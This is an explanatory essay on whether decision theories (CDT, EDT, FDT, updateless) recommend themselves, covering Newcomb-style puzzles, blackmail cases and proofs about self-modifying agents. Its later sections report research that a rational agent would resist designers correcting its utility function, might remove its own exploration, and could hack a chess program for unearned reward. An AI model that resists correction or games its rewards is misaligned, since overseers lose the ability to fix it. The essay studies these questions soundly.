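Rewriting itself earlier would not help the agent. The original code is older than anything the agent does, so every successor that CDT would install, even in the agent's first moment, has the same weakness. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that starts with CDT will not reach a satisfactory decision theory by improving itself. Their example is extreme, with a perfect predictor and a blackmailer who never takes risks, but the conclusion requires only someone who can predict the agent well from information that predates its first choice.

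### Can others exploit the successor?

If everyone who deals with the successor learns about it only after it is installed, the successor will act much like a policy-based theory, which evaluates whole plans or decision procedures rather than single acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop such theories, nevertheless thinks the successor is as easy to exploit as CDT.

His argument uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A causal decision theorist will accept any offer above zero, and will offer $9.99 to someone who is certain to refuse anything less. Arbital uses whole dollars and concludes that a policy-based agent playing against a causal decision theorist would get $9 of the $10 in either role if they knew each other's code.

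Yudkowsky thinks CDT would not recommend building a successor that refuses such unfair splits. Suppose a policy-based agent has simulated the CDT parent, worked out that it will build a successor that gives in, and decided to refuse any offer below $9.99 from that successor. The parent treats this decision as a fact it can't influence. A successor that insisted on an even split would then get nothing, while one that offered $9.99 would keep a cent. CDT therefore recommends building the second kind, so the policy-based agent's decision earns it $9.99.

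The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen disagrees, and has argued for building artificial agents that follow CDT. He thinks CDT is the best rule to give a program that affects the world only through its choices. If the program also has other effects, for instance because people read its code, a CDT agent will take them into account and install whatever program works best, so its designers don't need to identify that program in advance.

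Cohen also doubts that anyone could single out the successors of causal decision theorists for unfair treatment, because almost anything an agent does affects which agents exist later. Some humans are already causal decision theorists, so a bully who targeted every agent they had influenced would have to target nearly everyone, perhaps including policy-based agents. If the bully treats some kinds of agent fairly, CDT recommends building one of those. Linda Linsefors adds that a bully needs to know where the successor came from, so the successor could protect itself by hiding its history.

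Yudkowsky replies that causal decision theorists would all tend to build the same kind of successor, so an agent could exploit that successor without a general definition of a descendant. He accepts that causal decision theory might be good enough for an early AI system with a limited task, if the system considered only a narrow range of events and could not freely rewrite itself.

Cohen's objection is strong against a bully who classifies agents by their ancestry. It is weaker against the researcher in Retro Blackmail, who has one agent's original code and only has to predict what that agent will do. Hiding the successor's history wouldn't help, since the researcher already has the code. How exploitable the successor is in practice therefore depends largely on how many people have this kind of information and can use it to predict reliably.

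Retro Blackmail also raises a problem for leaving the choice of successor to the agent. The designers write the original code before anyone can steal it. If their program refuses to pay, the researcher will read this in the code and not release the virus. CDT therefore recommends that designers who expect such a theft write a program that refuses, which saves $100 million compared with one that follows CDT. Once a program that follows CDT is running, it is too late for CDT to recommend the same change.

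These arguments compare the successor with theories that are incomplete. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory general method for working out what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives.

### Choosing a disposition and choosing an act

Causal decision theorists can recommend the pill and still defend taking both boxes because the pill has two separate effects. It raises the chance that the opaque box is full from 1% to 99%, which is worth 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000. It also makes the agent leave $1,000 behind, whether the box is full or empty. After subtracting the pill's $100 price, the overall gain is $978,900. The agent benefits because the opaque box will probably be full when she chooses, even though she will then take the worse of her two options.

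In a passage that Arbital quotes, James Joyce compares Rachel, who takes the $1,000, with Irene, who refuses it. Rachel can admit that she would have been better off as the type who refuses, but Joyce says she is then "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz applies a similar distinction to blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose you can prevent your ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you do now can change that. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime faces a different question, because the design affects which problems the agent will meet.

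Schwarz adds that the engineer could keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. If the twins in the prisoner's dilemma valued each other's payoffs as much as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and one-sided defection 3. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other twin did, so CDT would require it. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer. Changing the agent's values may be good advice for an engineer, but it doesn't make CDT self-recommending in Meacham's sense, because his test holds the agent's utilities fixed.

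Arbital objects that the causal theorist needs two theories, one of rational choice and one of the irrational rules that rational people would impose on their future selves. A policy-based theory uses a single principle for both. Causal decision theorists can answer that choosing an act and choosing a rule for future acts are different questions, because a commitment made before the prediction can influence the predictor and an act after it cannot.

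That answer doesn't work as well for Satan's apple. Satan offers Eve the same pieces whatever her disposition, so committing to stop doesn't bring her better offers. A causal decision theorist could reply that Eve's other choices are part of the circumstances in which she makes each one, and that the commitment improves those circumstances. But nobody is rewarding Eve for being irrational, and her circumstances are bad only because she will follow CDT for the rest of the apple.

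## Do evidential and policy-based theories keep themselves?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends itself in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Its followers already take only the opaque box, so they have no use for a pill that turns people into one-boxers. This holds even after the predictor has acted, because deciding to become a two-boxer would still be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

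EDT can fail to recommend itself, however, if the agent learns something important before choosing.

### Seeing the boxes first

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If you can see a million dollars, your choice is no further evidence about whether the money is there. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000, so EDT requires you to take both. It also requires this if you see that the million is missing. The predictor foresees your choice, so it usually leaves the box empty.

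Meacham uses this case to show that EDT isn't always self-recommending. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Before seeing the boxes, an evidential decision theorist can expect $11,000 from following EDT and $990,000 from following a rule to leave the $1,000 behind whatever they see.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold, up to $979,000 at these odds, because it turns the case back into the ordinary Newcomb problem. I. J. Good's result that free evidence never has negative expected value doesn't apply, because looking isn't free when the predictor responds to what people would do after looking. Frank Arntzenius found a related weakness in evidential decision theory using a series of bets on baseball.

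Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a less artificial case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the passenger is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so their followers can't honestly promise to pay. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for people who wouldn't.

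### Evidential blackmail

CDT does as badly as EDT in the transparent-box and desert cases, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which only EDT does badly. An artificial agent that trades shares hears a rumour of a scandal at a company it has invested in. It gives the rumour a 0.4% chance of being true, and will lose $150 million if it is.

An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Otherwise the researcher sends nothing. The message explains this procedure.

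Once the agent has read the message, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal and that the agent will therefore lose only $100 million, while refusing would be evidence of a scandal and a $150 million loss. EDT therefore requires the agent to pay, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disposed to pay | Gets the message, loses $100m | Gets no message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
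| Agent disposed to refuse | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150m | $0.6m |

Before any message arrives, EDT values a commitment to refuse at $99.6 million more than continuing to follow EDT. But an agent that gets its first chance to commit after reading the message will decline to commit, because refusing is now evidence of a bad outcome.

CDT recommends refusing at both times, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. So CDT endorses itself here and EDT doesn't. The reverse happens in the ordinary Newcomb problem if the agent can choose a disposition before the prediction.

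Defenders of EDT often reply to cases like this by appealing to self-knowledge. Ellery Eells argued that people who know their own inclinations well enough usually learn nothing more from acting on them. This doesn't help here, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain using a version with termites instead of a scandal, because the message guarantees a link between the agent's act and the bad event. Even an agent almost certain it will pay would learn, if it refused, that the bad event was real.

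### Counterfactual mugging

CDT and EDT both recommend replacing themselves in counterfactual mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
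|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The table assumes a perfect predictor, but paying is the better policy in advance whenever the predictor is more than 50.5% accurate. Once you have seen tails, however, paying can't cause you to receive $10,000 and isn't evidence that you will, so both theories require you to refuse. Both would have recommended committing to pay if you could have done so before the predictor examined you.

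The theories disagree if the predictor examined you yesterday and the toss is still to come. Under CDT, a commitment to pay can no longer affect the prediction, so it would only cost you $50 on average. Under EDT, the commitment is still worth $4,950 on average because it is evidence that the predictor expected you to pay. The cut-off in CDT's successor theory depends on what the agent could influence when it installed the successor, while the cut-off in EDT's successor depends on what the agent had already learned by then.

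An evidential decision theorist may therefore never get a chance to commit. Meacham imagines someone who has known what is in both of Newcomb's boxes since they first had any credences. Even with perfect powers of commitment, this person would take both boxes, because they never expected to gain by doing otherwise.

### Choosing a plan instead of an act

Policy-based theories develop the idea that if an agent would have wanted to commit to an act, the act is rational even if the agent never made the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein define a policy as an assignment of an action to each observation the agent might make. The agent finds the best policy according to the credences it had before observing anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, the best policy includes paying on tails, so the agent pays when the coin lands tails.

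Meacham's version is called cohesive decision theory. It ranks complete strategies using the agent's initial credences *P*₀ and initial utilities *u*₀. For a strategy *S* and possible worlds *w*₁ to *wₙ*,

cohesive value of *S* = *P*₀(*w*₁ given *S*) × *u*₀(*w*₁) + … + *P*₀(*wₙ* given *S*) × *u*₀(*wₙ*)

This is the evidential version. The causal version replaces the probability of each world *given* the strategy with the probability that the strategy would bring that world about. In both versions, the theory itself prescribes different acts, so the agent needs no willpower or earlier resolution to follow it.

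An agent who chooses a policy using initial credences can still act on what it later learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) worries about someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then discovered a preference for hummus, since avocado seems to be the better choice by the earlier credences. The researcher Abram Demski replied that, even by those credences, the best policy is to choose whichever filling one turns out to like. Policy-based theories depart from ordinary updating only if someone's treatment of the agent in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

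The argument that cohesive decision theory recommends itself is short. It assumes that a decision theory is worth exactly as much as the strategy its users follow. A cohesive agent already follows a strategy with the highest cohesive value, so no other theory can be worth more by that standard. The agent will reach the same verdict at any later time, because the standard never changes. EDT lacks this stability because its followers re-evaluate their plans each time they learn something.

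The argument assumes that there is a best strategy, that the agent can carry it out, and that nobody reacts to anything about the agent except the strategy. Meacham calls his theory "appropriately self-recommending", but his definition of self-recommendation covers only rules that depend on the agent's *current* credences, utilities and options. He therefore offers a second version of the theory that uses the agent's current utilities and their present estimate of their initial credences. The two versions agree for an agent who remembers those credences and whose utilities haven't changed.

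It isn't obvious which credences should count as initial. Meacham thinks using the ones a person was born with is arbitrary, and prefers the ones a person ought to have with no evidence. The choice matters because an agent whose initial credences already took into account that the coin landed tails would have no reason to pay the mugger. Meacham also accepts that his theory has odd results, such as that the alcoholic should go to the bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

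### Updateless, timeless and functional decision theory

Choosing policies doesn't remove every weakness of CDT. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal agent who chooses a policy would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because the policy can't affect a prediction made from the agent's original code.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, adds the idea of evaluating a policy by what would happen if the agent's decision *algorithm* produced it, wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn found this idea independently. Identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma run the same algorithm, so each compares the payoff of 2 if both cooperate with the payoff of 1 if both defect. In Retro Blackmail, an algorithm that refuses to pay also leads the blackmailer to predict refusal.

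Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also evaluates an algorithm's outputs, but only after updating on observations. A timeless agent therefore refuses to pay the mugger after seeing tails, though before the toss it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, removes this problem. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an FDT agent that sees a full box considers what would happen if its procedure responded differently *to seeing a full box*.

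In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of that problem, the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes both boxes on seeing an empty one, a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full is worth $990,010 on average, and a policy of taking it is worth $11,000. FDT therefore requires leaving the $1,000, even though the agent can see the million.

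Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning roughly problems in which outcomes depend only on what the agent does or would do. They don't offer a proof, and one would be hard to give because there is still no general account of what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. Supposing that it did contradicts mathematics, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. If a foreign calculator displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, it could be computing something different, or computing the same thing but using the sign differently.

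One version of updateless decision theory, based on formal proofs, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a policy such that "if the algorithm selects this policy, this outcome follows" is provable in elementary arithmetic, and it selects the first such policy it finds. In Retro Blackmail, it starts with the outcome of losing nothing. It can prove that refusing leads to this outcome but can't prove that paying does, so it refuses.

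Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proved in 2014 that when this algorithm evaluates its own options, it selects the policy with the best provable outcome. A proof in arithmetic that the algorithm won't select some policy could lead it to choose badly, but no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. Such a proof would make the statement "if the algorithm selects this policy, the best outcome follows" trivially provable, however bad the policy was. The algorithm would then find a proof of that statement and select the policy, contradicting the proof that it wouldn't.

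The theorem is about choosing policies and doesn't show that the algorithm would keep itself if it could install another. It also covers only outcomes that arithmetic can prove, and the algorithm requires an impossible device that determines whether any given proof exists. When the same method advises a simple program that always picks the same option, the trivial proofs return and the method can recommend a bad policy.

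Vladimir Slepnev's bargaining game raises a different problem. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the total is at most 10. A human playing against an updateless agent knows that it can predict people, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Against a program known to always write 5, the human would have had reason to write 5, and the program would have earned $5. An updateless agent known to be a good predictor can therefore have a reason to want a cruder successor.

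Demski makes a stronger claim about a narrower class of cases. If a problem has only one player and we can describe it as a tree of chance events, observations and choices, then updateless decision theory gets the highest expected utility, calculated with its own initial credences. This is essentially the argument for cohesive decision theory, and it doesn't require an account of what would happen if an algorithm gave an output it can't give.

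### Why no theory recommends itself everywhere

All these results leave out environments that treat people differently because of the theory they use. If we include such environments, almost any theory can recommend its own replacement.

Suppose *T* is any theory that forbids choosing a smaller certain sum when a larger certain sum is available. An agent who uses *T* is about to choose which theory to use from now on. An examiner will then look inside the agent and pay it $1 million if it uses any theory except *T*. Nothing else depends on the choice. The agent is certain to get $1 million if it adopts another theory and nothing if it keeps *T*, so *T* forbids keeping *T*.

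The proof applies to CDT, EDT and policy-based theories. Adopting another theory causes the payment, which matters to CDT; it is evidence of the payment, which matters to EDT; and it is part of the best plan, which matters to policy-based theories. The proof does not apply to a theory that permits everything, but only because such a theory never forbids taking the smaller sum.

The failure is very weak evidence about whether *T* gives good advice, because the replacement could make exactly the same choices as *T* in every other problem and just reach them by a different method. The proof also requires a different environment for each theory. An agent who thinks examiners are as likely to reward *T* as to punish it, by the same amount, has no reason to switch.

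Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every setting, since a mind reader could pay people for following EDT. They therefore limit their claims to fair problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, including how it would behave if circumstances were different. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

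This definition isn't precise enough for a theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punisher looks only at acts, yet an FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might not. The case seems unfair to FDT, but nobody has a general method for turning it into an equivalent case that is unfair to CDT.

### Does the restriction build in the answer?

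In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his review of FDT, Wolfgang Schwarz questions what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. Evidential decision theorists understand this as evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. Causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on box contents the agent can't control. Schwarz thinks FDT comes out ahead only on a reading of "fair" that suits FDT. MacAskill likewise argues that it begs the question to say FDT gets more utility in the classic cases, since each theory claims to maximise expected utility as it understands the term.

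These objections are strong against the claim that FDT *outperforms* its rivals, because that claim needs a neutral measure of performance. They matter less for self-recommendation, where each theory uses its own measure. But whether a theory endorses itself still depends on the class of problems considered. CDT also endorses itself if we consider only single choices that nobody responds to in advance, and a causal decision theorist can call those the fair ones.

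A defender of policy-based theories can answer that their restriction excludes less. It allows predictors, blackmailers and copies, and rules out only people who care how the agent reaches its decisions. This is an advantage for an agent who expects to meet predictors, but it doesn't show that the agent is right to evaluate acts as parts of a policy, which causal decision theorists deny.

### Acts that are known to be worse

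The most common objection to policy-based theories is that they require an agent to choose an act it knows is worse than an available alternative. MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

His main example is called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated your choice and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying it expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone's future treatment of you.

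CDT and EDT require you to pay the $100, while FDT requires you to take Left and burn. A policy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time and leads to the bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

Demski replies that the description of the case already implies other possible outcomes, since it includes the predictor's reliability. He thinks we should evaluate agents across the whole process that puts them in front of the boxes. In that process, people who take Left hardly ever see a bomb. MacAskill can grant this and still insist that someone who *does* see the bomb should take Right, because the low probability of ending up there doesn't help them now.

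Another commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the prediction depends only on what you would do if you saw no bomb. The best policy is then to take Left if it looks safe and Right if you see a bomb, so updateless decision theory agrees with MacAskill. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left.

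Schwarz's case of someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 is also less clear-cut than it looks because, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain, FDT takes the blackmailer's mistakes into account. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000, and people who would pay always receive a demand. Refusing is then the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If the blackmailer errs more often, FDT recommends paying. But Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, so the disagreement remains for blackmailers who err less often than that.

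Schwarz also describes a person who would be miserable as a parent and whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, this person would probably not exist. They prefer a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children. A commenter objected that the father and every ancestor before him must have had the same reason, which becomes inconsistent if the link between generations is perfect. Schwarz answered that he only needs a probable link.

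None of these cases shows that FDT undermines itself. An FDT agent facing the bomb still prefers to take Left, and would not want to become a causal decision theorist for that choice. The critics object that this endorsement comes from still counting possibilities that the agent knows didn't happen.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by arguing that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, so the agent can't treat the prediction as independent of its choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse between fixed intuitions and suggests that theories like FDT are about commitments. On that reading, a causal decision theorist could agree that committing to Left before the predictor ran the simulation would have been wise, but still take Right on seeing the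 bomb if they hadn't made that commitment.

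## When does an agent that can rewrite itself leave itself unchanged?

CDT recommends its own replacement when predictors respond to the rule an agent follows. If nobody responds to the rule, we might expect an agent that maximises expected utility to keep its rule, even if it could switch to another at any time. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a version of this. They formalise Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it.

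### Acting and rewriting in one step

In the model, the agent acts at each time step and the environment responds with an observation. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of acts and observations.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action has two parts, an ordinary act and a choice of the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing the policy it already has. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and then follows whatever policy is best by that function. Learning from experience doesn't count as a modification, because a policy already takes the whole history into account. But a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock has modified itself.

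Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor *γ* below 1. With *γ* = 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general it is 1/(1 − *γ*).

### Three ways to value the future

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

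- A *hedonistic* agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its acts whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its later acts.

Let *γ* be 0.9, and suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per step if it keeps trying to win. If it no longer cares how it plays, the average will be 0.1. Counting from the next move onwards, the agents value their two choices as follows:

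| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, it can always get the highest possible value by making itself satisfied with everything. At worst, it will then care only about surviving to enjoy its satisfaction. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its utility function, so it might do so by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function unchanged.

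### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose an agent starts with a policy that is best by the realistic standard. According to the main theorem, every policy it later adopts will choose acts that are just as good, by the *original* utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen.

For the proof, suppose the agent's present policy is optimal and it considers adopting one that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, adopting that policy would lower expected value, so the agent doesn't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

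The theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting code to run faster. It also covers only histories that the agent can reach, so a later policy might choose badly in situations that the agent's earlier acts rule out.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result, and describes common kinds of learning agent that violate them:

1. The agent predicts future scenarios and evaluates them by its current utility function. Model-free agents, which learn from rewards without modelling their environment, don't do this.
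2. The agent can predict how a modification will affect its later policy. Off-policy learners such as Q-learning don't do this, because they evaluate acts as if the best policy would follow, whatever policy they will really use.
3. The utility function doesn't itself favour modification. This can fail if the agent is still learning its utility function.

Bill Hibbard published a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which argues that agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. As Everitt and colleagues describe his proposition, it shows that *some* optimal policy makes no modifications, which is enough if agents modify themselves only when they strictly prefer to. But ignorant agents also have such a policy, because they are indifferent between modifying themselves and not. The 2016 theorem covers *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent,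 however it breaks ties.

Neither result means that the agent's goals are good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its utility function. It might also stop itself from exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility. And the theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chessboard program to get rewards without winning, because the hack changes what the agent observes, not its utility function.

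### If the environment can read the policy

The theorem also requires the agent's beliefs to be *modification-independent*, meaning that its credences about the next observation can depend on its past acts and observations but not on which policies it has adopted. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and think it is reasonable if the environment can't see inside the agent. But what the theorem shows about self-recommendation depends largely on this assumption.

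Suppose an agent can choose its next policy just before the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads that policy. Ignoring discounting, the agent does best to install a one-boxing policy, for the same reason that CDT recommends the pill. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both is better. A policy that is optimal at every point by the realistic standard therefore takes both boxes, and an agent that starts with this policy will replace it before the predictor reads it.

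This agent meets all three of the review's assumptions. It judges by its current utility function, foresees what the new policy will do, and gets no utility from modification itself. It changes itself only because what it expects to see, a full box or an empty one, depends on its policy.

The model also excludes Satan's apple, a problem in which CDT fails even though there is no predictor. The model discounts future utility, so two histories that match for long enough must have nearly the same total utility. In Satan's apple, Eve stays in Eden unless she accepts infinitely many pieces of the apple, so two histories can match for any finite number of choices and still differ in whether she stays.

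In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a result that covers cases with predictors. They say that a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time. They assume a version of the fairness condition from the debate about FDT, under which utility can't depend on whether the agent needed to modify itself to behave as it does. Then for any policy that includes self-modifications, another policy produces the same behavior without them and has the same value. An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

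Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes only one big choice and never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent has to leave some things to work out later. They want a theorem in which the agent trusts its later self without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

### Why proofs are not enough

An agent can trust a successor without predicting each of its acts if it can prove that the successor will act well. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that agents of this kind have trouble approving successors that reason as they do.

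The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which applies to any formal system *T* strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can prove *S*. A consistent *T* therefore can't prove this conditional for every *S*, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones.

Now suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in *T* that the act is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule:

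1. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in *T* that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. The agent knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof in *T* that the act is safe. It therefore needs to prove, for each possible act, "if *T* proves that this act is safe, then it is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for acts that *T* can already prove safe.
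4. To approve the successor in general, *T* would therefore have to prove that every act is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent could approve a successor if it checked all the successor's possible acts in advance, but then it would gain little from having one. The problem also arises if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even confirm that its own reasoning was sound before the modification.

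### Partial remedies

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If we add to *T* the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, an agent using the stronger system can trust a successor that uses plain *T*. But that successor can only trust a successor that uses an even weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor look for proofs but not act, so that the first agent decides what to do with them. The first agent then needs to accept only particular judgements, not everything its successor might conclude. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. According to the paper, the problem is much harder when the successor can act.

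The 2025 blog post *Working through a small tiling result* changes what the agent has to prove. In its example, someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the chain of successors to accept the chocolate.

In the obvious design, a program accepts a successor only if *T* proves that the successor and all its later successors will accept chocolate. Such a program can't accept a copy of itself, because *T* would have to prove that *T* never wrongly approves a program that refuses chocolate. *T* could prove this only if it were inconsistent.

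The post's alternative is to call a program good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that *T* proves to be good in this same sense. The new program is designed to meet both conditions. *T* can prove this from the program's design, so the program accepts a copy of itself.

This works because the program no longer has to prove in advance that its distant successors will accept chocolate, only that each will come with a proof when the time comes. Anyone who trusts *T* can conclude that the whole chain is safe, but the program can't prove this using *T* alone. The fix is also fragile, as the post acknowledges. The program rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness *exists*, instead of the proof itself, although a designer who trusts *T* would consider that successor safe.

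### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this to study an updateless agent that chooses its response to one observation at a time, while uncertain how it will respond to other observations.

An agent that can rewrite itself can have a good reason to do so. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and an experimenter erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it pressed red the first time with probability *p*, pressing red now is worth 5*p* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *p*). It therefore presses red whenever *p* is above 2/3, and would do better with a rule that chooses both presses together.

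Demski and colleagues first assume that such problems don't arise, then prove a stronger theorem in which the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. The agent knows it will choose whichever act it rates highest, but needn't know which act that is. Each modification can change its response to only one observation, and can't trigger further modifications. Under these and some other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

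The most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as the value of the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent with limited time to think would rarely know this.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that if this estimate falls short by at most *ε*, and the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent rates no modification more than *ε* better than staying unchanged. The paper also argues that the agent's errors can shrink towards zero on average as it learns. In one version of the argument, the agent has to keep trying every combination of acts, though less and less often. This exploration may itself need protection, since Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may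 remove their own tendency to explore.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace perfect reasoning with logical induction, a method developed by Scott Garrabrant and others for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's project, mentions a limited tiling result for this method. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An updateless agent that uses logical induction would therefore need a way to act on its later, better beliefs about mathematics without losing the stability that comes from not updating.

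### When small mistakes add up

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that the agent always chooses the best act. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it only comes close. Suppose its initial choice has an expected value within *ε* of the best available. They prove that by step *t* its expected loss, measured from that step onwards, can be as high as

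min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*))

An agent that discounts the future gives little weight to distant losses. At the start, a loss of *δ* at step *t* counts for only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ*, so the agent can adopt a policy that will do great damage later and still be within *ε* of the best. With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, the loss can reach about 0.1 by step 23 and 1 by step 45. By step 67 it can reach 10, which is everything the agent could have gained. An agent that could not modify itself and stayed within *ε* of the best at every step would never lose more than 0.01 by this measure.

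Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong utilities, probabilities or discount factors. These errors can be costly, but the cost doesn't grow over time:

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | With *γ* = 0.9, *ε* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to *ε* worse than the best | min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*)) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utilities wrong by up to *ε* | 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*) | 0.2 at any step |
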